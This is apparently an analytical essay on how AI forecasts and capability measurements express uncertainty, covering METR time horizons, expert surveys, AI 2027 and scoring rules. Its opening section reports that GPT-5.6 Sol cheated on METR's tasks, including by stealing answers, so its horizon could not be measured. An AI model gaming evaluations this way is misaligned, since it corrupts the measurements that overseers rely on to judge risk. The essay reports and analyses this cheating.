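Counting cheating as failure assumes that the AI would have failed every time if it had followed the rules, and counting it as success assumes that it would always have succeeded. The two resulting estimates are worst-case bounds, a standard tool for missing data. If METR caught all the cheating, the horizon from honest attempts should lie between them, apart from sampling error. Any cheating that METR missed counted as success in all three estimates, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

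Leaving the attempts out assumes that the AI would have done as well on them as on the rest, which seems doubtful because an AI has more reason to cheat when it can't find an honest solution. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. With so few failures on long tasks to limit the estimates, some bootstrap samples gave horizons of years. The upper bound of 11,400 hours is 380 times the length of the longest task in the suite.

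METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you wear boots. That is a fair description of the instrument, but the scoring rules aren't equally arbitrary. The lowest estimate is the right one for someone who wants to know what the AI has shown it can do within the rules, but someone worried about what it might be able to do can't safely rely on that estimate alone.

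METR still used other evidence to reach a conclusion about risk. Benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, so METR didn't believe it could fully automate AI research. That judgement was more useful than any of the three horizons, although outsiders can't fully check it because it relied partly on OpenAI's scores.

### The estimates METR can stand behind

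METR adds a model's estimate to its chart once the model is public and METR has "a time horizon estimate that we can stand behind". By that standard, METR was right to leave GPT-5.6 Sol off the chart and to publish the three failed estimates in a separate report. Readers could then see what METR found and why it didn't trust the results.

The rule is less helpful when a model has no published time horizon. METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without one. METR explains that it has limited capacity, may skip releases and can take a long time to publish, but it doesn't give a reason for each model. Readers can't tell whether METR never tested GPT-5.5, hadn't finished testing it or got a result it couldn't defend.

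The reason a model is missing matters because a test is most likely to fail on the strongest models. Leaving out a weak model for lack of staff time hardly affects the trend, but if METR leaves out models because they are too good for its tasks, the chart will stop rising at the highest level those tasks can measure. A short label beside each missing model, such as "not tested", "in progress" or "no reliable estimate", would prevent most of this confusion.

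Doubtful estimates can also be presented with diagnostic plots. In a reanalysis of METR's data, Fithian recommends interpreting time horizons together with such plots, particularly as benchmarks grow to include longer tasks. A plot of successes and failures by task length would show immediately that the data become sparse above 16 hours. But most people who see a horizon quoted in the news will never look at such a plot.

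### Inflation and rising seas

Other institutions have had to decide how much of a distribution to draw. From 1996, the Bank of England published its inflation forecasts as fan charts, with shaded bands that widen further into the future. The bands covered 90% of the probability. The Bank did not draw the rest, but explained in a note that inflation could fall anywhere outside the bands on about 10 occasions in 100.

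The Bank of England's fan charts showed bands covering 90% of the probability and left out the other 10%. This told readers exactly how much probability was missing without claiming how extreme the outcomes could be. Readers couldn't tell from the chart how much of the 10% lay above the bands. In 1999 the econometrician Kenneth Wallis criticised the way the Bank built the bands, which could leave unequal probabilities above and below them when the forecast was lopsided. The Bank published the parameters of its distributions, so specialists could calculate the tails.

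In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and recommended dropping fan charts. He thought they conveyed little useful information and wanted the Bank to make more use of alternative scenarios. Unlike an extra shaded band on a chart, a scenario explains how a severe outcome could come about.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, faced a harder version of this problem when it projected sea-level rise in its 2007 report. Its range for the highest-emission scenario was 26 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This excluded future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, because scientists didn't understand them well enough. The IPCC disclosed the omission and said it couldn't provide an upper bound. Critics still worried that people would treat 59 centimetres as one, because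 the number is easier to repeat than the caveat.

The IPCC's 2021 report handled its extreme upper value better. Under very high emissions, it gave a likely range for sea level rise of 63 centimetres to 1.01 metres by 2100. It added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets, and showed this possibility as a dashed line outside the shaded range. People planning sea walls could therefore see the high projection, which the report marked as low confidence.

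Some newer climate models warmed by more than 5°C when carbon dioxide doubled, which was above the range the IPCC considered very likely. The IPCC suspected the models themselves, so instead of publishing their raw spread, it corrected the warming projections by combining the model results with observations of past warming and other evidence. Those observations counted against the hottest models, whereas the IPCC kept the ice-sheet outcome visible because a physical process could cause it.

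The upper bound of 11,400 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from missing data and a flat curve, and nobody has proposed a reason why the model would have a horizon that long, so it shouldn't be shown with a dashed line like the one for sea levels. A forecast in which AI speeds up its own development is closer to the ice-sheet case, because researchers can describe the process and argue about how likely it is.

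### Planners and headlines

People who prepare for severe outcomes need to see the upper tail of a forecast. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would prevent a $1 billion loss if AI passed some level of ability. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of AI passing that level is above 1%. If the forecast stops at the 90th percentile, they can't tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 5%, so they can't decide whether to buy it.

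Showing the tail also exposes forecasters' choices that readers might otherwise not see. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, few readers would have guessed that a scoring decision could change it by a factor of 24. Disclosure also helps when someone else has removed the evidence. METR's best guess that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up rests mostly on redacted reasoning, so readers can't check it. But Rodriguez reports that METR admitted they had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal, so readers know how much of the estimate they are taking on trust.

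Withholding a number may not stop people from using one. By November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* was discussing a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the non-profit 80,000 Hours. The chart used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If METR leaves a gap in its chart, outsiders will fill it with extrapolations, and METR is better placed than most of them to explain the uncertainty.

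The best argument for withholding an extreme upper value is that it looks far more precise than it is. In the invented 16-hour example, widening the 80% range for the doubling time from 2.67–6 months to 2.56–6.25 months would be hard to object to, but it would almost double the 99th percentile, from about 94,000 hours to about 183,000.

The chance of passing a chosen level is often more useful to a planner than an extreme percentile. In the same example, widening the range for the doubling time raises the chance that the horizon exceeds 16,384 hours, or about eight years of work, from 5% to 7%. This change is noticeable but much smaller than the change in the extreme percentile, and the probability is easier to use in a decision. Forecasters can publish such probabilities without the most extreme percentiles.

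The other worry is that a number can make headlines and do harm before METR revises it. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, investors study METR's chart intently, AI companies compete over their scores, and it may be only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart is holding up the global stock market.

This came close to happening in February. Five days after METR added Opus 4.6 to the chart, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the latest results had "turned the dial from feverish to panicked". Six days after that, METR corrected the fitting mistake that had inflated its recent estimates. Opus 4.6 was still well ahead of earlier models, so the story wasn't false, but part of the jump came from the mistake.

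These dangers justify keeping an unreliable value out of headlines and off the main line of a chart, but not leaving it out of the report. Journalists can misuse a number in an appendix, but readers can't correct for an omission they don't know about.

### Four values and what to do with them

The table applies this to a simulated training run, two upper bounds from METR and the outside extrapolation for Mythos Preview. The last column lists what forecasters or testers should give readers if they don't show the value itself.

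| Value | Problem | What to publish | What to disclose if the value is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³² training operations in 2030, from a simulation | Power supplies probably can't support it | The forecast with an uncertain cap | The limit and its source, the share of runs above it, and how the forecaster treated them |
| 55 hours, the upper bound for Mythos Preview | Too few long tasks | "At least 16 hours", a lower bound of 8.5 hours, and an arrow pointing upwards | That the upper end is open, which version of the test METR used, and that only five tasks take 16 hours or more |
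| 11,400 hours, the upper bound for GPT-5.6 Sol | Missing data after METR removed the cheating | No point on the chart, but a note linking to all three estimates | That METR tested the model, how each scoring rule changed the estimate, and how many long tasks had no data left |
| 87 hours, the extrapolation for Mythos Preview | Uncertain starting point and assumed jump | A range of at least 38 to 479 hours, drawn separately from measured results | That an extrapolation exists, what it assumes, and which way it differs from the measurement |

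METR met most of the requirements in the third row. It published the three estimates and explained the scoring, but said only that data had been lost for "several" long tasks. The exact number would have helped readers judge how much of the upper bound was due to the lost data.

Mythos Preview can stay on the chart but GPT-5.6 Sol can't, even though both have upper bounds beyond the longest task. METR had a usable lower bound for Mythos Preview and didn't know how far above it the time horizon was. For GPT-5.6 Sol, even the position of the dot depended on whether stealing the answer counts as passing the test.

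## How should spread be summarised, and whose uncertainty is it?

In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave an 80% range of 2027 to 2195 for the arrival of superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms people at intellectual work. Lifland's range was 2028 to 2165. Their 10th percentiles are one year apart and their 90th percentiles are 30 years apart, while each range covers well over a century. Each forecaster's own uncertainty is therefore much larger than the disagreement between them. A linear pool of the two forecasts would have a 90th percentile between 2165 and 2195, whatever the weights.

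Many published ranges show only how far apart forecasters' best guesses are and leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty. This can make a very uncertain question look almost settled.

### Doubt within a forecaster, disagreement between forecasters

In February 2026, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of AI safety leaders and thinkers, shared their forecasts for artificial general intelligence. Half of their median dates fell between about 2032 and 2037. That five-year range measures disagreement between respondents. It isn't any respondent's 50% interval, and a reader who took it for a forecast would be far too confident.

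The respondents also gave 25th percentiles, half of which fell between about 2028 and 2032. Someone near the middle of the group on both questions therefore put a quarter of their probability before about 2030 and half of it after the mid-2030s. Neither band shows how far that later half extends, and for Kokotajlo and Lifland most of the range is in the late part of the distribution.

Members of other groups disagree with each other much more. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research project AI Impacts, half of the median dates for automating all human work fell between about 2045 and some time after 2120. Automating all work is a more demanding milestone than most definitions of general intelligence, but who was asked probably matters more. The people at the summit work on similar problems and read many of the same forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would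 be if they had formed their views independently.

| Range | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 2027 to 2195 (superintelligence) | 80% of Kokotajlo's probability |
| 2028 to 2165 (superintelligence) | 80% of Lifland's probability |
| About 2032 to 2037 (general intelligence) | Middle half of 59 people's medians |
| About 2045 to after 2120 (all human work) | Middle half of surveyed researchers' medians |

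A survey can also report a confidence interval around the group's average, which shows how precisely that average has been estimated. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, plotted such an interval around the average forecast from the 2023 survey. It was narrower than the interval for 2022, and they warned that this was only because more people had taken part. With enough respondents, the interval would become very narrow even if every one of them was deeply unsure and no two agreed.

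Respondents may not realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their forecast date for human-level AI differed from the typical researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts has run its survey four times since 2016. The latest round, announced in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, had fewer respondents than the 2023 round, which had 2,778. Outsiders have examined the 2023 data closely, partly because it took several steps to turn the answers into the dates that people quote.

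For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of a probability and a time. Someone might put the chance of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people at 10% within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted each person's three pairs with a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has two adjustable parameters. They then averaged everyone's cumulative probabilities at each year (a linear pool with equal weights). For this milestone, the average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

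A curve with two parameters can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the fitting method sometimes matched two of a person's three answers and ignored the third. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely, which reduced the chance of a later date from one in ten to one in 5,000.

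Adamczewski refitted the data with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the group average barely moved. But the individual curves are the only record of each person's own uncertainty, so the flexible version is better for studying how unsure researchers are.

Gamma curves also rise to 100% eventually, so they cannot represent a respondent's belief that the milestone may never arrive. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) noted this limitation in *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports their survey of 296 researchers, run mainly in 2019, and advised caution about the far end of the curves.

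Zhang and colleagues also combined the curves differently. They took the median of each gamma parameter across respondents and built one curve from the two medians, instead of averaging the probabilities as they had originally planned. Both methods gave almost the same year for a 50% chance, around 2060, but the median method gave a steeper curve, so its early percentiles fell later and its late percentiles fell earlier. Two teams could therefore analyse the same answers and report the same year for a 50% chance, yet give considerably different years for the 90th percentile.

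Adamczewski ran into the same choice with the 2023 data. He took the median probability at each year, which describes the respondent in the middle, whereas the average gives everyone's tails some weight. He also merged the question about tasks with a similar one about occupations. These are his results beside the original ones for tasks:

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
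|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, tasks only, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Adamczewski, tasks and occupations, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's curve starts later, mainly because respondents expected occupations to take much longer to automate, yet it reaches 80% sooner. In his comparisons, the median always gave a more confident distribution. He said he had very low confidence that the median was an improvement, and for many purposes it isn't. A government preparing for early arrival needs to know that a minority of experts expect it, and the median can hide that minority completely. If 40% of experts give an event a 90% chance and the other 60% give it 1%, the median is 1% and the average is about 37%.

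Neither figure shows that split, so Adamczewski recommends drawing the range of individual answers around the combined curve. At 2048, where his median is 20%, a quarter of the experts gave a chance below 1% and a quarter gave one above 60%. Readers would struggle to guess that range from the curve alone, or from the year 2073.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The form of the question also changes the answer. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability of the milestone by a given year. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts assigned people to the two versions at random and kept each person on the same version throughout, so any large difference between the groups should come from the wording.

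Someone with a settled distribution in mind would give consistent answers whether asked for a number of years or a probability, but the researchers AI Impacts surveyed did not. When asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of AI doing every task, their median answer was 20 years. When asked for the chance within 20 years, their median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. After Grace and colleagues fitted and averaged the curves, the two versions still differed by a factor of two, at 17 and 34 years.

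The form of the question affected forecasts in other years too. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for years rather than probabilities shortened the forecasts by 57%, and the 2016 survey had shown an effect on every prediction question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 results, found no clear guidance in earlier research on which version is more accurate. Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight. That is reasonable when neither is known to be more accurate, but it makes the 2047 date a compromise between two sets of answers, and the confidence interval around it doesn't account for uncertainty about which version to use.

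The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger. The average forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that it could do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ, but respondents may have pictured robots when asked about occupations, or become more cautious after forecasting the automation of surgeons and truck drivers one at a time. Whatever the reason, many respondents seem to have worked out their forecasts while reading the question, and the 69-year difference between the two wordings is a better guide to how firm those forecasts are than any band on the chart.

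### Panels and platforms

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a three-year panel in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public every month. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. For quantities, panelists give percentiles as well as a central guess, so the institute can estimate a pooled distribution that includes each person's uncertainty and the disagreement between them.

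On a yes-or-no question, a single probability expresses all of a person's uncertainty, so any spread in the answers is disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, reports that a quarter of the panel's experts put the chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at only 30%. A median between those figures would represent a view that many of the experts reject.

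The institute has had trouble with this distinction. In one question, it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each description. It first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three outcomes. After readers objected, it revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

The two quantities can be very different. A panelist might feel certain about how AI will develop but expect colleagues to split evenly over whether to call that progress moderate or rapid. That panelist would answer 50% for each, and the number would measure expected disagreement about a label, not uncertainty about AI.

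The panel's forecast for general intelligence has a similar structure. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median date among experts, if this happens, was 2050. A headline of "experts expect AGI by 2050" would omit that condition. For one person who held both views, the chance by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%, and their unconditional median would be later, at the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution. The group's answers can't be combined as exactly, because the person with the median probability may not be the person with the median date, but the unconditional date would clearly still be later than 2050.

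On Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, users shape a whole probability distribution on screen. Many of its date questions have an open upper end, so a forecaster can put some probability on "later than the last date shown" without saying how much later. For date questions, Metaculus combines everyone's distributions into a weighted mixture, giving recent forecasts more weight, and shows the median with the 25th and 75th percentiles.

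That mixture includes individual forecasters' uncertainty, unlike the band from the summit. But if a question's range stops at 2100 and 30% of the pooled probability lies beyond it, we know only that the 75th percentile is later than 2100. Any copy of the chart should include that 30%, because a curve that ends at 70% can otherwise look like an unfinished forecast.

### What the year in *AI 2027* meant

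The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The year in the title was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year in which he thought general intelligence was most likely to arrive. Many readers took it as the year by which the team thought general intelligence was more likely than not. 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but by publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

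The launch announcement explained this clearly enough, although the scenario's title gives only the year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that the team had kept the scenario at 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's mode "and because it would be annoying to change". It suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", since other members of the team had later medians. That corresponds to about the 20th percentile in a forecast of dates.

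After the project released its new model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that the authors had postponed their prediction. The project replied in January with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which said that the articles had wrongly implied that the authors had ever been confident in 2027, and had compared the old mode with newer numbers of a different kind. Some articles had also attributed the model's default output to Kokotajlo when it came from Lifland's inputs.

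The change is much smaller when we compare medians from the same forecaster. Kokotajlo's median for general intelligence had moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years. Measuring from the mode of 2027 instead makes the change appear a year longer. Lifland's median was January 2035, so mistaking it for Kokotajlo's adds four more years.

Some of the newspapers' numbers came from running the model once with every input set to its median, not from taking the median of many simulations. The project reports the two separately because they can give noticeably different dates. Suppose a milestone has two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. Setting both stages to their median of two years gives a total of four years. But the nine equally likely combinations total 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, and their median is seven.

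The project accepted part of the blame because it hadn't shown its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It had contacted the publications, and the only one that replied denied any error in its article.

The mode, or most likely year, seems a fair basis for a detailed scenario, which has to happen at some particular time. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the aim was to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that the whole team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to it. But the mode is a poor basis for a title, because people remember a year in a title as a deadline, and the most likely year can still be unlikely.

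### One forecast, many numbers

The most likely year in a forecast (the mode) may come before the forecaster thinks the event is more likely than not to have happened. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then.

An invented forecast makes the comparison easier. Suppose the wait for a milestone has a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 years and an 80% range of 2.5 to 40. All of these statements about it are true:

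| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Mode | 3.1 years |
| Median | 10 years |
| Mean | 18 years |
| 50% range | 4.8 to 21 years |
| 80% range | 2.5 to 40 years |
| 95% range | 1.2 to 83 years |
| Chance within 5 years | 26% |
| Chance within 20 years | 74% |

From the same forecast, an advocate of urgent action could truthfully report the mode and a sceptic the mean. The chance of arrival is 14% before the mode and 71% before the mean. Two forecasters with identical beliefs could also appear to disagree about uncertainty if one published a 50% range and the other a 95% range, because the 95% range is five times as long.

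The median is usually the safest single number. In the 2023 survey, the median wait for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people entered enormous numbers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) had the same problem on a smaller scale. AI researchers in that survey guessed when their colleagues would expect AI with subjective experience. The median guess was 2050, but the mean was 2074 even without the answers of 9999 or above.

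An 80% range is a reasonable default. The outcome is as likely to fall outside a 50% range as inside it, yet many readers will treat the ends of that range as limits. A 95% range depends heavily on the far tails, where the shape of the curve matters more than anything the forecaster knows. In the invented example, the upper end of the 95% range is 83 years, and few people could explain why they chose 83 over 60 or 120.

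Probabilities by fixed dates avoid some of these problems. They work even if the milestone may never arrive, and people can match them to decisions with their own timetable. For instance, Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance that the milestone arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later or never. A candidate for office can use those figures more easily than a median of 2030.

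A single percentile gives little information about the rest of the distribution. When the AI Futures Project reconstructed Kokotajlo's past views, the only number it could find for 2018 was a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. It turned this into a median of "something like 2070". Assuming a constant yearly chance would instead give a median of about 2061. The original forecast doesn't contain enough information to determine which median is closer to his view at the time.

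Adamczewski suggests reporting two points from the forecast and how much the experts disagree. For the survey, he would say that the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103, then give the range of individual answers at each date. If limited to one sentence, he would keep both dates and drop the median. This is also good advice for a single forecaster, with the probability of "never" added if it isn't zero.

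### Bars, fans, curves and dots

Charts with many AI systems use error bars because they are compact. An error bar marks the ends of a range but doesn't show where in the range the probability is concentrated, and its ends look like limits. A fan chart like the Bank of England's suits forecasts of a level, and people can also read it horizontally to see when a given level might be reached. On a fan chart of the 16-hour example from the start, a horizontal line at 1,024 hours would cross the 90th percentile of the level at 16 months, the median at 24 and the 10th percentile at 36. These times are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date, respectively.

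A density curve draws attention to its peak, the mode, so readers may repeat the mistake people made with *AI 2027*. Readers also find it difficult to judge the area under part of the curve by eye, and the axis can't show the chance that the milestone never arrives. A cumulative curve is less intuitive at first glance, but readers can pick a year and read off the probability that the milestone arrives by then. If the milestone might never arrive, the curve levels off below 100%.

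Dot plots replace the curve with a small number of equally likely outcomes that readers can count. With 25 dots, each representing a 4% chance, Kokotajlo's forecast would have seven dots in the current presidential term, nine in the next, three in the one after, and six later or never. This format loses detail in the tails, since an outcome with a 1% chance gets no dot.

Fernandes and colleagues tested several of these displays in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018). Participants decided when to catch a bus and earned more for better decisions. People who saw a plot with 50 dots made decisions worth 97% of the best possible expected payoff, five percentage points more than people who saw no uncertainty (95% confidence interval: 2 to 8 points). Cumulative curves did nearly as well. Written probabilities did worse, and the results depended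 on which probability the text gave.

The choice of axis can matter as much as the type of chart. On a linear axis, the part of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 above the 12-hour estimate is eight times as long as the part below it. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, it is only about twice as long. The logarithmic axis fits the way METR's errors arise and keeps early systems visible, but it makes the 66-hour upper bound look much closer to the 12-hour estimate than it is.

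A logarithmic axis can move the peak of a density curve. In the invented forecast with a median of 10 years, the peak is at 3.1 years on a linear axis and at 10 years on a logarithmic one, because the linear curve shows probability per year and the logarithmic curve shows probability per doubling of the wait. A caption that calls the peak "the most likely date" is correct only for the linear chart.

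Many readers struggle with logarithmic axes. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano and colleagues showed about 2,000 US residents the same COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. Asked which of two weeks had more deaths, 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. Charts of AI progress often use logarithmic axes because steady doubling appears as a straight line. A newspaper that reprints such a chart could at least label a few points in hours and working weeks.

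*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) found that giving a numerical range did little to reduce people's trust in numbers or their source. The paper reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This is relevant to forecasters who may worry that wide ranges will make people trust them less.

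These three studies used bus times and published statistics, not AI forecasts. The ranges were minutes or a few percent, and a bus passenger soon finds out how accurate the display was. No participant had to interpret a range like 2027 to 2195, which readers may take as an admission that the forecaster knows nothing. An experiment could test this by showing people Kokotajlo's forecast as a single year, an 80% range, a cumulative curve or a set of dots, then asking how likely they think arrival is by 2030.

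## Have the stated ranges held up?

Some forecasts of AI capability have now reached their target dates. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's benchmark scores, and sometimes the scores were far above the forecast ranges. But extrapolations from those benchmarks appear to overestimate what AI can do in real work.

### Scoring a distribution

The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. For 80% ranges, it should be about 80%. Coverage doesn't measure how wide the ranges are or how far outside them the misses fall. A forecaster could get 80% coverage by giving an extremely wide range on four questions out of five and an extremely narrow one on the fifth.

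The quantile loss, or pinball loss, scores one percentile at a time. If *q* is the forecast value for percentile *p* (written as a fraction) and *y* is the outcome, the loss is

*p* × (*y* − *q*) if *y* is at or above *q*

(1 − *p*) × (*q* − *y*) if *y* is below *q*

Lower scores are better. For a 90th percentile, an outcome one hour above the forecast gives a score of 0.9, and an outcome one hour below gives 0.1. The expected score is lowest when the outcome is nine times as likely to fall below the forecast as above it, so forecasters do best by giving the 90th percentile they believe.

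The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. It equals twice the average pinball loss over all percentiles, and there is a simpler way to calculate it:

CRPS = average of |*X* − *y*| − ½ × average of |*X* − *X*′|

*X* and *X*′ are independent random draws from the forecast. The first term measures how far the forecast is from the outcome, and the second gives credit for the uncertainty the forecaster stated. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the size of the error.

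Suppose two people forecast a time horizon. One gives equal chances to 3, 4 and 5 hours, and the other to 2, 4 and 8 hours. Each forecast's lowest value is its 10th percentile and its highest is its 90th.

| Outcome | Forecast | Inside the 80% range? | Pinball loss at the 90th percentile | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Narrow | Yes | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 4 hours | Wide | Yes | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 7 hours | Narrow | No | 1.8 | 2.56 |
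| 7 hours | Wide | Yes | 0.1 | 1.67 |

When the outcome is 7 hours, both forecasts are three hours away on average, but the wide one scores better because it gets more credit for its spread. If 4 and 7 hours were the only possible outcomes, the wide forecast would have the better expected score whenever the probability of 7 hours was above one in three.

The CRPS depends on the units. If horizons are measured in hours, the invented 16-hour forecast from the start would get an infinitely bad score whatever happened, because its mean is infinite. Counting doublings instead makes the score finite and stops the longest horizons from dominating the average.

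### Four surprises can have one cause

Suppose four benchmark scores all exceeded a forecaster's 90th percentiles. If the percentiles were right and the scores were independent, the chance of this was 1 in 10,000, so the forecaster was almost certainly overconfident. But if the four scores depended on the same new AI models and rose together, the chance could have been as high as 1 in 10.

A record with no outcomes above the stated 90th percentiles is also weak evidence of calibration. Over four independent questions, a calibrated forecaster has a 66% chance of such a record, while a forecaster whose stated 90th percentiles are really 80th percentiles has a 41% chance.

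With *n* outcomes, and a correlation of *ρ* between one outcome exceeding its percentile and another doing so, the equivalent number of independent outcomes is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Twenty outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent ones. Even with 100 independent outcomes, random variation would typically put 7 to 13 of them above a correct 90th percentile. No forecaster of AI capabilities has a record anywhere near that long.

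### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group set up a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Participants gave probability distributions for the best AI score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

The largest surprise was on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best score at the time of the forecast was 6.9%. The forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far upper tail of the combined forecast. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on a video benchmark, but slower on a test of how well image classifiers resist attempts to fool them. Those two results were towards the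 edges of the forecasts but not extreme.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which might explain some of the misses but probably not the one on MATH. Lifland, who had published his own forecasts for the contest, thought there was a 90% chance that he would have put his 95th percentile below the actual MATH result even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, who could draw any distribution they liked. AI's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

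The miss was larger because the 50.3% result happened to come out on the day of the deadline. Had it come out a day later, the score at the deadline would have been much lower. A forecast for a fixed date has to allow for such jumps, because a single release can bring years of expected progress.

One reader suggested checking how quickly scores on earlier benchmarks rose soon after their introduction. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who had looked at a dozen such cases could have justified a much longer upper tail for MATH, but the median would still have been too low, since the outcome was four times the forecast.

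### The persuasion tournament

The next large test began in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in each subject, who made forecasts between June and October of that year and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

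The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to four AI outcomes that happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

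How strongly this favours the experts depends on how correlated the outcomes were. If the four were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000, so the evidence would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But all four depended on better language models. With the strongest possible correlation, the chance of all four happening would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The evidence would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

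The participants didn't underestimate technology in general. They greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by 2024. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes a year for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, or another that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that these formulas had an advantage, because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend formula. Short-term accuracy had no clear relationship with people's views on long-term risks, so knowing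 who predicted 2024's benchmarks well is little help in deciding whose forecast for 2050 to trust.

### Better medians for 2025

Forecasters did better in a survey about the end of 2025. AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments, ran the survey, and Epoch AI analysed the 421 participants' answers. Most participants were fairly junior, 73% reported some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

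| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
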